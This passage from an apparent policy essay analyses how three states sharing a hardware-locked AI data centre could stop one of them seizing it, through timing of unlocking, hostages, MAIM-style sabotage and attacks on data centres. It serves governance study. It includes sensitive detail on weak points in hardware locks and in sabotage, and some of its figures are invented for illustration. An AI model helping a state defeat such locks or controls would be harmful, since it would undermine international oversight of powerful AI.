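Slower retraining makes no difference here, because the unlocking takes longer. Retraining speed starts to matter when A has 200 benches or a software flaw to exploit, since retraining is then the slowest step. B and C therefore cannot simply add up the delays from their safeguards.

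A can probably add benches more cheaply than designers can make each accelerator harder to open, so the number of benches is a weak point. B and C have the most control over their own decision time. The time A needs to gain its advantage has the widest plausible range, from days to years, and nobody can measure it beforehand.

### How much warning other proposals allow

Proposals for AI treaties give some idea of how much time governments might need. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before it leaves an agreement. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to compete with the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12, so four months' notice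 would let the members leave in time to stay ahead. This does not help B and C much, because A already has the data centre and is very unlikely to give notice before seizing it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving AI chips into monitored facilities and banning groups of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. That would make it hard to train a frontier model in secret. But 13 H100s have enough memory for the trillion-weight model in the example, so A could run a stolen copy on a group of chips within that limit.

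*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the comparison above. In its mathematical model, two countries pause AI development, and one may secretly resume. The other has to detect this and restart its own programme before the cheat overtakes it. Because both countries keep building data centres during the pause, a cheat who starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. In the main example, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 if it cheats after two. Detection within ten months would therefore be soon enough if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

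Gan also gives a formula for two equal countries. Suppose a cheat wins by making as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in the first 12 months, and research capacity doubles every year. If the cheat starts *d* months into the pause, the other country has this many months to respond:

*12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))*

This gives 12 months at the start, 7 after one year and 3.9 after two.

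In the model's main example, each month of delay in responding to cheating shortens the pause the countries can sustain by about four months. The pause can last 18.9 months if they can restart as soon as they detect cheating, 14.8 if restarting takes a month, and 10.9 if it takes two. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. But the same problem would arise in the three-country example if A's data centre kept growing, because a response plan that was fast enough when the site opened could be too slow two years later.

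### How soon a lead becomes irreversible

People who expect a lead to become decisive quickly are usually thinking of AI that does AI research. Scher and colleagues think that such AI could produce substantially superhuman systems within "months or a few years". Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development goes from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months. In Gan's version, progress speeds up so much that the second half of it takes only the last three months. If that is roughly right, a seizure three months before the end would give A as much progress in those three months as a seizure at the start would give in 15.

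However, a cheat that takes the lead has not necessarily won. Gan points out that the model assumes a country loses its strategic position when a cheat overtakes it. In the main example, the cheat overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting. The cheat's lead is therefore decisive only if the cheat can use it while it lasts. This is less reassuring for B and C, which have no programme of their own to restart.

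Sceptics expect factories, armies and politics to slow A down much more than any of this suggests. A model might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but A would still have to find materials, build a production line, test the weapon and train people to use it, and officers and officials would have to cooperate. Data centres take at least four months to build even when their owners are rushing to finish them, and Iran would have needed about a year to turn its uranium into a weapon. If A's advantage depends on work like this, gaining it could take years, and even a slow response might arrive in time.

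This argument is strong for anything A has to manufacture, but weaker for AI research that A can do in its existing data centre and for an attack on B's and C's computer networks, which needs no factory. Aarne and Petrie doubted that a decisive act could be over within hours, and that still seems reasonable. But it could take days or months rather than years, and B and C would not know which kind of advantage A was pursuing. They would be unwise to rely on the sceptics' timetable unless they could also respond in time if A moved faster.

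### When AI helps to break the locks

In the cases so far, people do the work of defeating the locks. A could also use AI models, which in 2026 were already finding serious flaws in widely used software that organisations had to hurry to repair. Such a model could test attacks on copies of the licence software without risking any accelerators. If the joint model were still encrypted, A would have to use a weaker, downloaded model.

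AI would probably shorten the search for a method more than the hands-on work. In the table, a 60-day search gave B and C a margin of 90 days. If AI cut the search to six days, the margin would fall to 36 days. A technician would still need two hours for each accelerator, unless the AI found a faster procedure or a flaw that opened them all at once. Experiments on the chips are also harder to speed up, because somebody has to set up the equipment and a failed attempt may destroy the chip.

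B and C can use AI as well. While control is still shared, the three states could use the joint model to look for flaws, then repair them. This is worth doing for software, but a chip's circuits can't be changed after it leaves the factory. A would also see the list of flaws, so the repairs would have to reach every accelerator before A decided to exploit a flaw.

### Fewer accelerators each year

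Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and so reduce the number of accelerators A has to unlock. Harack and colleagues assume that these methods may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to spread training over several small sites with little loss of efficiency. They therefore think inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods, partly because such research allows developers to train more capable models every year under a fixed limit on computation.

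Suppose that the number of accelerators A needs for the same purpose falls by three quarters each year, which is again an invented rate. The 10,000 in the first case become 2,500 after one year and 625 after two. With the same 20 benches, the time needed to unlock them falls from six weeks to about ten days, and then to less than three days. Locks of the same strength therefore protect B and C for a much shorter time.

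Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help whoever has the most computing power, so the largest developers should stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. This is a good answer if law-abiding countries have most of the accelerators. In the example, however, A has all of them, so B and C would have to shorten the licences or decide faster as the methods improve.

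## Deterrence and mutual hostages

Even with short licences and a plan agreed in advance, B and C may be too slow to stop A. They could instead accept that a seizure is possible and try to make the consequences for A so severe that it never attempts one.

### Promises with something at stake

Ancient rulers sometimes sealed a peace by sending a son to live at the other ruler's court, where he was safe only while his father kept the peace. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling explains why giving a hostage can help the giver. A promise is hard to believe if its maker will clearly gain by breaking it later. If the maker first hands over something they would lose by breaking the promise, keeping it becomes the better choice, and the other side can believe it.

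Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who wants to free a victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim is willing to promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the victim talked. He also describes the nuclear balance as a vast exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population hostage while those people remain in their own country.

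Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*. Suppose a supplier can make a customer's parts cheaply, but only by building a specialised plant that will be nearly worthless if the customer leaves. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting a bond that it forfeits if it cancels. A customer who already plans to leave will be reluctant to post one, so the offer is also some evidence that the customer intends to stay.

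The supplier may, however, invent a breach to keep the bond. Williamson therefore recommends hostages that the giver values and the recipient does not. A family portrait, for example, would be safer to hand over than a gold bar that the giver values equally. Alternatively, both sides can make investments that lose their value if the exchange ends, so that neither gains by ending it.

### What A could put at risk

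In the three-country example, B and C have paid for machines in A, but A has nothing comparable in B or C that they could hold hostage to deter it from seizing those machines.

They could correct this by placing machines that A needs on their own territory, which was part of the reasoning behind the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among nations. Suppose A's banks, hospitals and ministries rely on 10,000 accelerators in B. If A seized the joint data centre, B could switch off those accelerators. But A could then move the services onto 10,000 of the 40,000 accelerators it had seized and use the rest to run 7,500 copies of the joint model, down from 10,000 copies. The move might cause chaos for a few weeks, though A could prepare for it.

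Supplies such as new chips and power transformers are easier to cut off, but an embargo works slowly and A can build up stocks beforehand. (Unusual stockpiling would at least give B and C a warning.)

Money is the simplest hostage. A could deposit $200 billion in B and C and agree to forfeit it after a seizure. This is the gold bar that Williamson warns about, since B and C might be tempted to declare a breach to keep the money. It would be safer to have an outside arbiter decide and to send any forfeited money to someone other than B and C. Even a large sum may not be enough to deter a seizure. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine. However, Russia had not posted that money as a bond, and the freeze came after the invasion had begun.

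### Nexperia

The 2025 struggle over Nexperia tested both legal control and the use of supplies as hostages. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It produces many of its silicon wafers in Europe, but a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cuts and packages most of the chips.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law that let it block or reverse the company's decisions, citing serious failings in its management. A Dutch court suspended the Chinese chief executive a few days later. China then banned exports from the Dongguan plant. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to follow local managers and said they could refuse instructions from headquarters. In late October headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the plant looked for Chinese suppliers instead. Carmakers ran short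 of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow some exports again, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The two halves of the company remained in dispute.

The Dutch court's authority over the parent company did not give headquarters control over a plant in China. B and C should not expect a contract that makes them part-owners of the data centre in A to give them control over it either. After a seizure, the technicians would have to choose between obeying a foreign court and obeying the police at the site.

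Each side also held a hostage, since Europe had the wafers and China had the packaging. This mutual dependence did not prevent the dispute, but it meant that both sides were hurt, which probably helped bring them back to talks. The company at stake made cheap, ordinary chips, and neither government could have gained permanent dominance by winning. The threat of losing a few weeks of car production would do much less to restrain a government that expected a seizure to settle the balance of power.

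### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threatening the AI system itself. They argue that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rival great powers would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

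A state that carried out its threat would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a milder attack gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that attack is enough, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development.

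MAIM requires that states can see what their rivals are doing and disrupt it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they can do both today. Frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and chip supply chains are fragile. MAIM also needs a red line, a step that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human help.

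MAIM's supporters have described the threat in different ways. According to *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's original authors, the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because its purpose is to disable a project before it succeeds. Retaliation would punish A even for a successful seizure, whereas sabotage would make the seizure less likely to succeed.

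### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI progress for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state might also attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence.

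Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, which would improve visibility. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a working threat to obtain the inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the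 American power grid, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

Much of this argument does not apply to shared control. B and C know where the data centre is, have inspectors inside and can define the red line in the treaty, for example as the expulsion of those inspectors. They would recognise an open seizure far more easily than the United States could judge a secret Chinese laboratory, but they could still miss the theft of a copy.

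Another objection is that the threat may not change a determined state's decision. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its programme, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. The objection is weaker for shared control, because A already has a share in a working system and could lose it if an attempted seizure failed.

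However, sabotage is less effective against a finished model than against one in training. B can no longer spoil the training run, and if its hackers damage a copy of the weights, A can load another. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of A's accelerators, the remaining 35,600 could still run 8,900 copies of the joint model.

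### Withholding a signature

Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc can disable much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew its licences. They call it a less explosive variant of MAIM.

B and C would be much more willing to refuse a signature than to bomb a data centre, because refusing kills nobody and they can reverse it the next day. This makes the threat more believable. In the example, however, the veto isn't mutual, because B and C hold none of the joint accelerators and A therefore has nothing to switch off. If each state held a third of the machines, all three would be exposed to a veto.

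Unlike the veto, a missile would work even against accelerators that A had unlocked. B and C could make refusing to renew licences their first step in any escalation. If heat from the site then showed that A had broken the locks, they could more easily justify a stronger response.

### Attacking the data centre

Attacks during the 2026 war with Iran gave some evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. On 1 March, the second day of the war, drones hit sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. Amazon reported direct hits on two buildings in the United Arab Emirates and damage from a strike near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region were badly impaired. Services were still disrupted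 days later. Amazon warned of a long recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

Drones were therefore enough to disable large commercial data centres for days at least. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the United States and China could not hit hundreds of AI-related targets in each other's territory without nuclear weapons. B and C would have only one main target, although A would probably defend it better than Amazon defended its buildings. Even a successful attack might not stop A from using the model. Some customers of the disabled data centres moved their work elsewhere, and if A had copied the weights to another site with 400 unlocked accelerators, it could still run 100 copies of the model after losing the data centre.

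The attacks are weak evidence of whether B and C would dare to strike, because Iran was already at war and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think that if A has nuclear weapons, threats of retaliation could deter a strike. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. B and C might prefer A's domination to the risk of nuclear war.

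Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China feels threatened. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. These are one person's estimates and concern a race, but the second suggests that even a great power that expected to lose nearly everything might fail to attack effectively.

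B and C would have to act early, because a running system could help A defend itself. Mazarr argues that whoever reaches superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack. A less capable system might first make cyberattacks ineffective by finding and repairing flaws in A's software. Improving A's missile defences would take longer, since A would have to build and install equipment. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence rests on ballistic missiles alone and becomes dangerously unstable.

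Protecting the system also conflicts with keeping it open to attack. Delaney lists measures for people who want MAIM to work, including building data centres in remote places, where a state could sabotage them with less loss of life, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. B and C need very strong security to keep A's engineers from taking the weights. The same security would protect the system from B's and C's hackers after a seizure, leaving them fewer options short of bombing it.

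Two alternatives from RAND put less emphasis on attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its society and AI infrastructure better able to withstand harm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose using resilience to deter conflict. B and C could protect their power grids, military networks and nuclear forces so that A would gain less from a seizure. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could impose its will. If he is right, resilience may be enough, but relying on it alone would be a great risk for B and C.

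### When a seizure pays

A simple comparison shows how hostages and threats fit together. If A weighs its choices like a gambler who cares only about averages, a seizure pays when:

*chance of success × prize > forfeited hostages + expected retaliation*

The prize is what A gains from sole control beyond what it already gets from sharing. Expected retaliation is the chance that B and C retaliate multiplied by the damage they would do.

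As an invented example, suppose A has deposited $200 billion and expects a 30 per cent chance of retaliation that would cost it $1 trillion. Its expected loss from a seizure is $200 billion plus $300 billion, or $500 billion. If the seizure has a 50 per cent chance of success, it pays only when the prize is worth more than $1 trillion to A.

This assumes that A pays the penalties whether it succeeds or fails. But a government that expects permanent dominance also expects to take its deposit back, and to be safe from retaliation. It will count the penalties only if it fails, so the comparison becomes:

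*chance of success × prize > chance of failure × (hostages + expected retaliation)*

The table shows how large the prize has to be in each case.

| Chance that the seizure succeeds | Prize needed if A always pays | Prize needed if A pays only when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $500 billion |
| 90% | $556 billion | $56 billion |

Expecting to recover its losses makes little difference to A at a 10 per cent chance of success, but at 90 per cent it cuts the prize A needs by nine tenths. Hostages therefore work worst against a government that is confident of winning, which is the kind B and C should fear most. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the related argument that a catastrophe could make penalties after the fact useless, so AI agreements should use hardware that prevents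 violations as well as deterring them.

A fixed hostage cannot deter a party that values the prize highly enough. If A values sole control at $100 trillion, roughly the world's output in a year, $500 billion in penalties will deter it only if its chance of success is below about 0.5 per cent. Doubling the deposit to $400 billion raises that threshold only to about 0.7 per cent. To deter A at an even chance of success, the penalties would have to reach $50 trillion, or $100 trillion if A expected to pay only after failing, and no country could deposit that much.

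Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI treaty with a penalty larger than their gain. This would make a breach unprofitable if the penalty were imposed, but the state that broke the treaty may have become too strong to punish. Manheim suggests that a future superintelligence could also learn from the agreement how to remedy the breach that created it. That would help B and C only if the system remained committed to the remedy after A had retrained it.

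The comparison may exaggerate the temptation, because leaders do not always decide by average outcomes. MIRI notes that a cautious government might refuse a gamble with a high chance of failure even if the prize were large enough to justify it on average, but that fear or ambition could make leaders accept more risk than usual. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose how fast to develop AI, and find that cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risks of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first. A government in A that feared losing control of the joint model might likewise hesitate to remove its safeguards in a hurry.

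Nuclear weapons in B or C could also change the result. A would probably not believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre. But Schelling pointed out that a threat can work by leaving something to chance, since a crisis may escalate even if nobody intends it to. If A valued the damage from a nuclear war at $1,000 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of one would add $10 trillion to its expected losses, 20 times the other penalties combined. But B and C would run the same risk, and would have to convince A that they accepted it.

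B and C can also reduce what A expects to gain from seizing the hardware. Strong locks and a fast response lower A's chance of success. Protecting their own networks reduces what A would gain if it succeeded, as does giving A a generous share of the joint system's output. These measures do not require B and C to threaten anyone, and A cannot cancel them by recovering a deposit.

Whatever hostages B and C choose, they have to convince A that it won't lose them if it honours the agreement. Schelling stressed that a threat needs such an assurance. If A thinks it has an even chance of losing its $200 billion deposit in some unrelated quarrel, seizing the hardware adds only $100 billion to its expected loss. If A is sure that B and C will take the money anyway, the deposit gives it no reason to hold back.
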